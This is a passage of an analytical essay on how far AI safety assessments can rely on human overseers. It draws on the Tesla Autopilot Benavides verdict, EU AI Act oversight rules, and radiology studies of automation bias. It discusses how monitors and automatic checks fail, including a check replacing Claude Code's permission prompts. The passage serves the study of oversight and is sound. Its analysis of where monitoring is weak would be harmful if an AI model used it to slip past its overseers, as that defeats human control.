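Courts usually encounter the weakest overseers after a crash. In the best-known case, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019, with Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, switched on. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the crash. Autopilot would have limited the car to 45 miles an hour on that road, but McGee had pressed the accelerator and was going 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but didn't brake or sound a warning about them. It ran through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously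 injured.

McGee was clearly a weak overseer, and Tesla had data showing it. In three months of owning the car, he had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car disabled Autopilot because he wasn't paying attention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash, he already had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another. Despite this data, Tesla had neither given him further training nor significantly restricted his use of the feature.

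Other drivers might also expect too much of the car. In a survey Tesla had commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, about 7%, thought the car could drive itself. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether the driver was engaged. Tesla wrote in its manual that the steering feature was for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on a two-lane country road.

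Florida law has two tests for a defective design, and foreseeability matters in both. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that without it the product was not reasonably safe. Manufacturers don't have to make a product that can't hurt anyone, or choose the safest possible design.

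The victims' experts said Tesla could have disabled the steering feature for a week after three forced disengagements, or prevented drivers from using it on unsuitable roads, which the plaintiffs said Cadillac's Super Cruise already did. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that a jury could reasonably find that defects in the design were a substantial cause of the crash.

The jury did so in August 2025. According to The Express Tribune (2025), jurors assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. They set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee was not a defendant and will not pay his share. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case appears to be still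 pending. Electrek, a news site that covers electric vehicles, reports that a Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of such systems died in committee in March.

It mattered that the victims were bystanders. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). In most states, a driver who sued would have collected nothing if the jury had divided the fault this way. The law of fault treats an overseer hurt by their own inattention differently from a stranger hurt by someone else's, much as the argument from third parties does.

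The verdict supports the weakest-overseer standard only in part. The jury put twice as much blame on the overseer as on the maker. It also considered only one driver and one crash, and didn't have to decide what harm rate would be acceptable among Tesla's worst drivers. Nobody knows what McGee would have done without Autopilot. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, thought he had become complacent because he believed the car would make up for his lapses. But she conceded that it would be speculative to say he wouldn't have reached for his phone in a car without the system. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. It is very hard to compare how an individual weak overseer would do with the AI and without it.

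### Drunk and sleeping overseers

The main objection to the standard is that no system that needs supervision could meet it, because some drivers are drunk and some fall asleep. Tesla made a similar point when it asked Bloom to set the verdict aside, saying that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers" (Stempel, 2026).

In *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups argue that whether a product is reasonably safe can't depend on how its most reckless users behave, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash in this case. They add that if makers have to pay for every misuse of a new safety feature, makers may stop offering such features, and the careful majority will lose the benefit. The groups represent manufacturers and insurers, who would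 save money if the court agreed, but the same worry about lost benefits supports the average standard.

Supporters of the weakest-overseer standard reply that it covers only *foreseeable* overseers. But any carmaker can foresee that some of its customers will drive drunk. If "foreseeable" means only "predictable", the standard includes people like them and the objection succeeds.

One way to give "foreseeable" a useful meaning is to consider, as in Florida's risk-utility test, whether a reasonable change in the design would have reduced the harm. A sleeping driver is then relevant only if an affordable design would help, such as a car that can detect closed eyes and stop. Such a design can remove the sleeping person from the role of overseer, as a lockout does, instead of making them better at it. Monitoring doesn't always prevent disaster, however, as shown by fatal crashes in cars with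 Ford's BlueCruise, which watches the driver with a camera.

Makers sometimes win in court. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that the jury cleared Tesla in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. The claim was on the driver's side, so the verdict doesn't show how a jury would treat a pedestrian hit by a drunk driver.

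A regulator who has to decide before any crash can use the tail average instead. Suppose that some of the weak overseers in the worked example are replaced by people who are asleep, who oversee 0.1% of the system's activity and miss every error. The harm rate under the single worst overseer rises from 0.8 to 1 per 1,000 actions, but the average for the worst-overseen tenth of activity rises only from 0.8 to 0.802. The regulator doesn't have to decide whether sleeping drivers are foreseeable, because they count in proportion to how much they drive. This also answers the objection that no system could pass, since a system could pass if it made few enough errors or had a good enough way of removing inattentive people.

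Automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane might have saved Benavides Leon, but the Chamber's brief argues that it could also make cars brake for hazards that aren't there and cause rear-end collisions. A feature that protects people from weak overseers can therefore endanger people whose overseers are careful.

In the worked example, a redesign might halve the weak overseers' harm rate, from 0.8 to 0.4 per 1,000 actions, but raise the careful overseers' rate from 0.05 to 0.1 because of false alarms. Per million actions across both groups, it would prevent 40 harms among weak overseers and cause 45 among careful ones. The old design is better by the average standard, and the new one is better by the tail average. Five extra harms per million may be acceptable if the redesign halves the risk to the people most at risk, but 500 would not be. A regulator who adopts the weakest-overseer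 standard therefore also needs a limit on how far the average may rise.

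## The case for not counting on the overseer's attention

A regulator who applies the average standard has to estimate how many errors overseers miss, and one who applies the weakest-overseer standard has to estimate this for the overseers who are hardest to study. A third view avoids the estimate by judging the system as if overseers missed every error, which means setting the miss rate to 1 in the formula for the harm rate. The system is then acceptable only if the AI makes few errors, automatic checks stop most of them, or the remaining errors can't do much damage.

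The system in the worked example fails unless its maker cuts the error rate from 1 to 0.2 per 1,000 actions or adds an automatic check that stops at least 80% of the errors. With a check that stops exactly 80%, 200 harmful errors per million actions reach the overseers. If they miss 12.5% of these, as in the example, only 25 get through. But overseers may miss a larger share, because the errors that slip past the check may be the most plausible ones and people who see fewer errors may look less carefully. If they missed half, 100 would get through. The figure of 200 doesn't depend on anyone's attention, so it still holds when the product spreads to less careful users.

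Makers can also limit a system's abilities. A carmaker can stop a steering feature from working on roads it wasn't designed for, and a company can give a coding agent a copy of a database instead of the original. Making actions reversible also helps. If deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days, a wrong deletion is usually only an inconvenience. Somebody still has to notice the loss in time, but whoever needs the file will find it missing without having to monitor the system. Nobody can reverse a crash or a leak of customers' data, so protection against those has to come beforehand.

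### Green's critique of oversight policies

The most detailed case against relying on overseers concerns governments' use of algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents that call for people to oversee algorithms, such as the risk scores some American judges see before deciding whether to release a defendant. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that most of the evidence suggests people can't reliably do what any of these policies expect.

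A restriction on solely automated decisions is easy to get around, because an official who signs whatever the computer recommends may satisfy it. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. London police checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. American judges erred in the other direction, often overriding recommendations to release defendants. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Under policies that call for meaningful input, the overseer is usually supposed to understand the algorithm, but in some experiments explanations made people trust its recommendations more, even wrong ones.

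Green's second complaint is that a promise of oversight makes bad algorithms look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use it if it can't change any. A court that doubted the score's accuracy should have barred judges from using it until it was more accurate.

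Green wants governments to assume that human oversight doesn't work until someone shows that it does. He doesn't want them to remove the overseers and let the algorithms run alone. Under his proposal, an agency would test the algorithm together with the people using it, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with practitioners. It would publish its reasons for adopting the algorithm, get approval from the public or an accountable body such as a city council, and keep monitoring afterwards. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, he would rely mostly on the algorithm, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse.

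People can oversee algorithms poorly and still catch some errors. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff had overridden many of the tool's errors.

### Clinicians as the last safeguard

Doctors who oversee AI are usually also treating patients. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) describe a doctor who sees what looks like a harmless cyst on a patient's thyroid ultrasound, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, they have to do extra paperwork and reassure the patient, and they may be liable for the delay if the AI is right. This doctor has noticed the likely error and still has reasons not to correct it, so making doctors more attentive would not solve the problem. Toro-Tobon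 and colleagues argue that such arrangements shift responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins, calls the burden on physicians "almost superhuman" in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025).

Critics of clinician oversight differ on how much a safety judgment could ever count on it. Adler-Milstein and colleagues call reliance on watchfulness unreliable, but they also suggest designs that would make it work better, so they would presumably give a well-designed system some credit. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a more radical proposal by the legal scholar Nicholson Price. He wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited oversight roles for now, and in the long term to evaluate medical AI as an independent tool that works without constant supervision. He argues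 that medicine is too rushed for careful oversight, especially where money is short. Poor hospitals may have the least time to check the AI, even though they may benefit from it most.

### The moral crumple zone

It seems unfair to blame overseers for harms they often can't prevent. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the title term to people who take the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

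One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. One of them pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. When the plane's angle became extreme, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped, only to start again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. American news coverage focused on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

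Elish finds the same pattern in the rules for certifying autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. This standard in effect gives the pilot full credit, since it treats anything that goes wrong after a timely handover as the pilot's failure.

Elish isn't against automation, which she says has made flying significantly safer. She also gives a case in which the manufacturer was blamed instead of the operators. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, while its display showed the technicians that it had not delivered a dose when it had. George McGee, who took most of the blame in the Benavides case, fits her idea only partly, because he could have braked at any time.

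### What different kinds of oversight can catch

"Human oversight" covers very different jobs. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and achieving "synergy", in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. They also describe oversight in which someone reviews the system's results in bulk over days or weeks. The table below compares five arrangements, from a final approval click to joint decisions and later review.

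| What the person does | Errors they can catch | Errors they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to approve a proposed action | Those visible in the proposal, such as a command that deletes the wrong folder | Omissions, and harm that depends on facts not on the screen |
| Takes over when the AI asks | Failures that the AI recognises | Failures that the AI doesn't recognise, or that leave too little time |
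| Checks the AI's answer against the evidence | Wrong findings, and omissions if the person searches for them | Errors that look right once the person has seen the AI's answer |
| Decides first, then compares answers with the AI | Errors on which the two disagree | Errors that both make |
| Reviews results in bulk | Patterns, such as worse performance after an update | Single cases, where the harm has already happened |

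Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm if they had to reach a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. This arrangement saves little time, because the person still does the whole job. It also fails if the person defers to the algorithm whenever the two disagree. Clicking to approve takes only a second or two, but it protects against much less. Anyone who counts oversight as a safeguard should therefore count only a specific procedure, tested as people will actually carry it out.

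### What the EU AI Act requires

European law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The European Commission's *Article 14*, as amended in 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, override its output, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

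According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers (the organisations that use these systems) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

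Requiring awareness of automation bias asks little, given that urging people to pay attention had no effect in vigilance experiments. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) worry that providers will treat the duty as met once they add a notice. They also think the Act puts the duty in the wrong place. Providers control the interface and instructions, but deployers control workload and working conditions, which also cause automation bias. Article 26, which covers deployers, doesn't mention the bias. They argue that courts should read a similar duty into Article 26, and that providers should have to show that their measures work.

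A breach would be hard to prove because one bad decision rarely shows that the overseer was biased. A court would probably rely on experts to examine the overseer's working conditions, for instance by checking time stamps for signs of inattention. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) predicts that compliance tests will range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A regulator would need the experiments to learn how much the overseers contribute to safety.

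None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, education and law enforcement. For AI in regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that these products include medical devices, so the later date covers radiology software. The amendment also weakened a duty that already applied. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, organisations still have to help staff who work with AI learn about it, but no longer have to ensure that they understand it well enough.

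### What it costs to give no credit

Aviation is a difficult case for the view that overseers should get no credit at all. Under that view, an autopilot that disconnects when its sensors fail would be unacceptable, yet planes that combine such autopilots with human pilots have become very safe. Level 2 cars would also be unacceptable, unless they turned out not to need the human supervision that defines them. Google accepted something like this conclusion for its own cars. Elish reports that the company changed the focus of its self-driving programme after deciding that it couldn't reasonably solve the problem of handing control back to a human.

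Rejecting the system in the worked example would also mean 75 more harms per million actions. Defenders of the no-credit view can reply that the 75 is an estimate, which depends on knowing how many errors the overseers miss. This is a better reply than saying that overseers may stay in place as an extra margin of safety, because that doesn't help people harmed while a useful system is off the market.

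Automatic checks also miss errors. Suppose a check stops 85% of the errors in its maker's tests but only 60% in real use, where the errors are less obvious. The system in the example would appear to pass, letting through 150 harmful errors per million actions, when it actually let through 400. A check built on the same kind of model as the AI may also have the same blind spots. That is a reason for caution about checks like the one that has replaced most of Claude Code's permission prompts.

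Still, a machine is easier to test than a population of people. Engineers can run a check on a million examples, fatigue doesn't affect it, and every customer can have the same version. The remaining worry is errors that nobody thought to test for.

People can also turn checks off. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking that would probably have stopped it in time, but Uber had disabled that feature whenever its own software was driving. The crash is evidence for trusting an automatic safeguard over a bored human, but only if someone makes sure the safeguard is on.

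A no-credit rule gives makers no reason to use what people know and the software doesn't, such as that a patient had an operation last month. Suppose an AI makes 0.2 harmful errors per 1,000 actions, or 200 per million, and so passes without any overseers. Overseers who miss 12.5% of its errors would cut the harm to 25 per million. If the maker dropped them to save money because they earned no credit, 175 more people could be harmed per million actions. A regulator can prevent this by requiring oversight separately, as the EU's AI Act does.

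Even assuming that overseers do nothing can be too optimistic, because some interventions cause harm. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the instruments didn't directly show the cooling water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started. More than a third of the reactor's core melted. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias could likewise lead people to reject good AI output too often. A safety assessment therefore has to count harmful interventions even if it gives no credit for helpful ones.

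Green's burden of proof handles most of these problems better than refusing to give any credit for oversight. Suppose a maker plants one known error in the AI's output for each of 100 randomly chosen overseers, and 70 of them stop it. The regulator can then be 95% confident that overseers stop at least about 62% of such errors on average. It could therefore allow the AI about 0.53 harmful errors per 1,000 actions instead of 0.2.

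But a regulator that does this is applying the average standard with a cautious estimate. If it used the catch rate of the worst tenth of overseers, it would be applying the weakest-overseer standard. Once makers can earn credit, the third view is mainly a rule about what to assume when good evidence is missing or the overseers are likely to change after the test.

### Who answers for the harm

A radiologist who signs a report can explain the decision to the patient and can lose their licence over it. If no person has that role, it may be harder to hold anyone responsible.

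Green replies that oversight policies already shield the wrong people from blame. Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would place responsibility on the leaders who chose the system and the companies that sold it. The Therac-25 case suggests that a manufacturer can be held responsible when the operator had no real chance to prevent the harm. But existing rules may make this difficult. A US federal regulation, for example, makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flying the autopilot does.

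A person can also be accountable for a system even if their oversight doesn't count toward its safety assessment. A hospital could require a radiologist to sign every report while the regulator assessed the software as if the radiologist caught no errors. The radiologist would then be accountable for errors the regulator had assumed they would miss, which is unfair unless the hospital or the software's maker takes on most of the liability.

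## How widely overseers differ, and whether the weak ones can be identified: radiology

If every overseer missed the same share of an AI's errors, the average standard and the weakest-overseer standard would always give the same verdict. Their verdicts differ in the worked example because the weak overseers there miss 16 times as large a share as the careful ones. That ratio was invented, so it matters how large real ones are. It also matters whether a hospital can identify the weak overseers beforehand. If it can, it may give them a second reader or withhold the AI from them. Otherwise, it has to accept or reject the AI for everybody.

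Reader studies give radiology unusually good evidence on both points.

### An experiment with 140 radiologists

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists*, measured how AI changed the performance of 140 radiologists who assessed chest X-rays from 324 patients for 15 conditions, such as a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. Each radiologist read 60 cases. The 107 who worked for companies that read scans remotely saw the AI's predictions for half their cases. The other 33, from a Vietnamese hospital group, read every case both with and without them, with two weeks between sessions.

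The AI and the radiologist each gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each condition. The investigators took the average probability from five experienced chest radiologists as the truth, and a radiologist's error is the distance from that average. If the experts' average is 80, and a radiologist says 70 alone and 76 with the AI, the error falls from 10 points to 4, so the AI's effect is a gain of 6. A point of error is one percentage point of probability, not one missed disease per 100 patients. A radiologist who moves from 20 to 10 on a healthy patient has reduced their error without changing any decision.

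Without the AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from 6.1 to 14.2 points. The AI's average effect was close to zero. Its effect on individual radiologists ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.4, and the effects for the middle half spanned 0.8 points. These numbers are small partly because most of the 15 conditions are rare, so radiologists correctly give them a probability near zero and have little room to improve. When the radiologists judged whether an X-ray was abnormal, the effects ranged from a loss of 8.9 points to a gain of 5.6.

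The radiologists' skill varied much more than the AI's effect on them. Unaided sensitivity ranged from 20% to 93%, while the AI raised sensitivity by 2 to 12 percentage points. Its effect on specificity ranged from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 3. On these figures, the AI made nobody worse at finding disease, but some radiologists still found much less of it than others. A regulator who required even the weakest radiologists to meet a fixed standard might therefore reject an AI because of people who would fail that standard without it too.

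### Separating real differences from luck

Brief tests make people look more different than they are, so Yu and colleagues corrected their results with empirical Bayes. This method estimates how much of the spread is due to chance and pulls each person's result toward the average accordingly.

The method starts by estimating how much people truly vary:

true variance = variance of the measured results − average squared standard error.

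It then adjusts each result:

adjusted result = average + *k* × (measured result − average),

where *k* is the true variance divided by the sum of the true variance and that person's squared standard error. Someone who read many cases has a small standard error, so *k* is close to 1 and their result barely moves.

Suppose an AI changes radiologists' scores by +1 point on average, and the measured changes have a standard deviation of 5 points (a variance of 25). Each radiologist's measured change has a standard error of 4 points (a variance of 16). The true variance is then 25 − 16 = 9, so the true standard deviation is 3 points, and *k* is 9/25, or 0.36. A radiologist who measured 9 points worse with the AI has an adjusted change of 1 + 0.36 × (−9 − 1) = −2.6 points. That radiologist probably does get worse with the AI, but by much less than the 9 points measured.

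In the same example, an investigator might want to find the tenth of radiologists whom the AI harms most. The results below apply if the true changes and the measurement errors both follow normal distributions.

| Group | Average change with the AI, in points |
|---|---|
| Worst tenth by measured result, as measured | −7.8 |
| The same people, if tested again | −2.2 |
| The tenth who truly do worst | −4.3 |

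The raw results make the tail look almost twice as bad as it is. They also lead the investigator to choose many of the wrong people, so the chosen group does better on a second test than the true worst tenth would. With four times as many cases per person, the chosen group's true average would be −3.4, closer to that of the true worst tenth.

An investigator can estimate the −4.3 from the average and the true standard deviation, and so can apply the weakest-overseer standard without knowing who is in the worst tenth. A hospital needs to identify the weak overseers only if it wants to treat them differently.

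The adjusted results have their own bias, because they vary less than the true ones. In the example, their standard deviation is 1.8 instead of 3. Yu and colleagues' range of −1.3 to 1.4 comes from adjusted results, so the true range is probably somewhat wider.

### Trying to predict who benefits

Hospitals know how long their radiologists have worked, what they specialise in and whether they have used AI before. Yu and colleagues tested these three characteristics in the 136 radiologists who answered a survey. The figures below, from the study's supplement, show how much the AI reduced each group's error.

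| Group | Average gain, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 years' experience | 0.20 | −0.21 to 0.62 |
| More than 6 years | 0.00 | −0.27 to 0.26 |
| Chest specialists | 0.12 | −0.27 to 0.51 |
| Other radiologists | 0.07 | −0.22 to 0.35 |
| Had used AI tools | 0.14 | −0.11 to 0.38 |
| Had not used AI tools | −0.06 | −0.56 to 0.45 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Combining the three characteristics in a model didn't help either. The radiologists predicted to gain more gained 0.07 points, and the others gained 0.09. A perfect predictor would have split the radiologists into a half that gained 0.47 points on average and a half that lost 0.36.

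However, the intervals are wide enough to be compatible with the less experienced group gaining about two-thirds of a point more than the other, which would be most of the gap that a perfect predictor could find. Yu and colleagues showed that these characteristics are not reliable guides, but experience could still have a moderate effect.

Yu and colleagues also asked whether radiologists who did badly without AI gained more from it. Using the same readings to measure a radiologist's unaided skill and their improvement can mislead, because a run of bad luck makes the radiologist look both unskilled and greatly improved. They therefore measured the two on separate cases. Each extra point of unaided error was then associated with only 0.08 points of extra gain, which was not significantly different from zero. When they deliberately used the same cases for both, the figure rose to 0.36 and looked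 highly significant.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, has since found a weak predictor of who improves with AI, using a larger set of 227 radiologists from the same project. Martin counted an assessment as accurate when the radiologist and the experts fell on the same side of 50%. Average accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.6% with the AI. Accuracy alone narrowly failed to predict who improved, but it became predictive once Martin also considered calibration, meaning how closely a person's average confidence matches their accuracy. Radiologists one standard deviation less accurate improved by about 0.7 percentage points more than equally well-calibrated colleagues, and those one standard deviation better calibrated improved by about 0.5 points more than equally accurate colleagues.

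Someone who is often wrong but knows it may be more willing to take good advice. But the effects are small, and neither was significant in a subset of 140 radiologists meant to match the earlier study. Martin didn't register the analysis in advance. Thirty-five of the radiologists also saw the AI's output on a second look at the same image, so part of their improvement may come from looking twice.

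Unaided skill does predict quite well who will do worst while using the AI. A hospital worried about its weakest radiologists needs to know this more than it needs to know who gains most. In Yu and colleagues' data, a radiologist whose error was 4 points above average without the AI would have an error about 3 points above average with it, so the weakest radiologists were largely the same people with or without this AI.

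### When the AI is wrong

Those results cover all cases, and in most of them the AI was close to the experts. When its probability was within 20 points of theirs, it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average. But overseers matter to safety mainly when the AI is far off, and in the rare cases where it was off by more than 80 points, it increased the radiologists' error by about 17 points.

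Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested such cases directly in the experiment described earlier (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the supposed AI, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often each group, including the moderately experienced readers, put a mammogram in the right category of suspicion.

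| Readers | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience clearly helped, but the gap between the weak and strong groups was much smaller than in the worked example. If every wrong rating is a miss and each group does a third of the work, the average miss rate is 70% and the inexperienced group's is 80%. A regulator who based the AI's permitted error rate on the inexperienced group instead of the average would lower it by only an eighth, and one who gave the radiologists no credit would lower it by 30%. In the worked example, the same two changes lower the limit from 1.6 errors per 1,000 actions to 0.25 and 0.2. If radiologists in practice were as easily misled as these, the choice between the standards would matter less than improving the AI.

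That conclusion depends on an artificial setting. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that the figures don't carry over directly to practice, because the simulated AI was wrong far more often than a real product should be. It's unclear which way this setting biases the results. Readers in the study might have become suspicious after seeing so many errors, but readers in a clinic have a real patient to worry about. A wrong category also doesn't always cause harm.

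The experiment provides little evidence about differences within each group. Each person saw only 12 wrong suggestions, so even if every reader in a group had the same 20% chance of being right on each one, their results would have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. The inexperienced readers' results had a standard deviation of 14 points, so almost all of that spread could be luck. The experiment therefore supports treating trainees as a group with more caution, but it can't identify which of them are weak.

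Newer studies with few readers suggest the same. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in arteries), and the AI sometimes marked one that wasn't there. When it did, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

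Radiologists using AI can also miss cancers that they would have found alone. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an experiment by Yan Chen's team in which ten readers used a commercial AI. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. But for healthy women whom the AI wrongly marked, the readers made fewer false alarms with it than without it.

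### When the best readers have the most to lose

An older study found that computer assistance harmed the strongest readers most. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed an experiment in which 50 radiologists, radiographers and breast clinicians each read 180 mammograms twice, once with and once without software that marked suspicious areas. The FDA approved the software in 1998, so it is much older than current AI. The original investigators had found no significant effect on average.

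Povyakalo and colleagues ranked the readers by the sum of their sensitivity and specificity, and the cancers by how many readers missed them without the software. The software raised the 44 weaker readers' sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered the six best readers' sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points.

One plausible explanation is that the best readers had more correct decisions that a missing mark could change. The software marked only 4 of the 15 harder cancers. Without it, the best readers found 40% of these cancers and the others found 29%.

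The evidence for this is thin, however. The fall of 14.5 points amounts to about 13 readings out of 89, and Povyakalo and colleagues drew the boundaries between the groups after seeing where the effects were largest. They also used the same unaided readings to choose the best readers and to measure their decline, which would make those readers seem to get worse even if the software had no effect. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate cases. Povyakalo and colleagues thought it unlikely to matter in their study because readers' overall ability was not significantly correlated with their sensitivity, but with a p-value of 0.08 and only 50 readers, that is not very reassuring.

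### Why the studies seem to disagree

Yu and colleagues averaged over all cases and found that experience hardly predicts which radiologists benefit from AI. Dratsch and colleagues found that experience makes a large difference, but they looked separately at cases where the AI was wrong, so both findings can be right.

In an invented example, an AI reads 97% of images correctly. A trainee's accuracy rises by 2 percentage points when the AI is right and falls by 60 when it is wrong. A senior colleague's accuracy rises by 1 point when the AI is right and falls by 30 when it is wrong. The trainee's average gain is 0.97 × 2 − 0.03 × 60 = 0.14 points, and the colleague's is 0.07. No realistic study could tell those averages apart, even though the trainee loses twice as much accuracy as the colleague when the AI is wrong.

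A regulator needs both kinds of measurement, because a radiologist may benefit greatly from an AI and still be poor at catching its errors. The overall effect shows whether the AI does more good than harm, while the miss rate in the harm-rate formula depends only on what happens when the AI is wrong.

Differences in case difficulty may explain why Povyakalo and colleagues' result also seems to contradict the finding that experience protects people. Dratsch and colleagues used mammograms that readers at every level would probably have rated correctly about 80% of the time with good advice, so bad advice could greatly reduce everyone's accuracy. The cancers in the older study were harder, and only the best readers were accurate enough for bad advice to have that effect.

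### Experience in the newest studies

Many recent studies report that less experienced readers gain the most from AI. AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much* (2026) describes an experiment by Severin Schramm's team, in which 12 doctors wrote down what they saw on 40 brain scans and then received suggestions from a language model. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (2025), radiologists in Singapore read mammograms with and without AI. The table shows how often the doctors' top three diagnoses for a brain scan included the right one, and the share of breast cancers the radiologists found.

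| Readers | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brain scans: neurology and neurosurgery residents | 43.2% | 62.6% |
| Brain scans: radiology residents | 59.6% | 74.4% |
| Brain scans: neuroradiologists | 83.1% | 87.5% |
| Mammograms: junior residents | 56.9% | 61.6% |
| Mammograms: senior residents | 55.4% | 64.1% |
| Mammograms: consultants | 68.5% | 70.5% |

In both studies, the residents improved significantly with AI and the specialists didn't, but the residents with AI did worse than the specialists without it. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* (2026), a review, concludes that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts without closing it. That fits Yu and colleagues' finding that people who do worse unaided usually still do worse with AI.

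The pattern is less certain than you would expect from the number of studies. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (2026) pooled studies of AI that finds small growths in the lungs. Junior readers' sensitivity rose by 17 points and senior readers' by 11, but the senior figure came from a single study, and studies defined "junior" differently. The review therefore advises against concluding that juniors benefit more. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (2025) found 13 studies with usable results for individual readers, but many of them had only one reader at some level of experience and so can't separate the effect of experience from that reader's habits.

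Some investigators do report each reader's results. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (2026), sensitivity rose for all 13 readers, by 18 to 66 percentage points. Specificity didn't improve for three of them. Luck will have widened the range of sensitivity gains, but the results are good evidence that this AI didn't make any of the readers much worse at finding abnormalities under test conditions.

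### How radiologists treat AI alerts in practice

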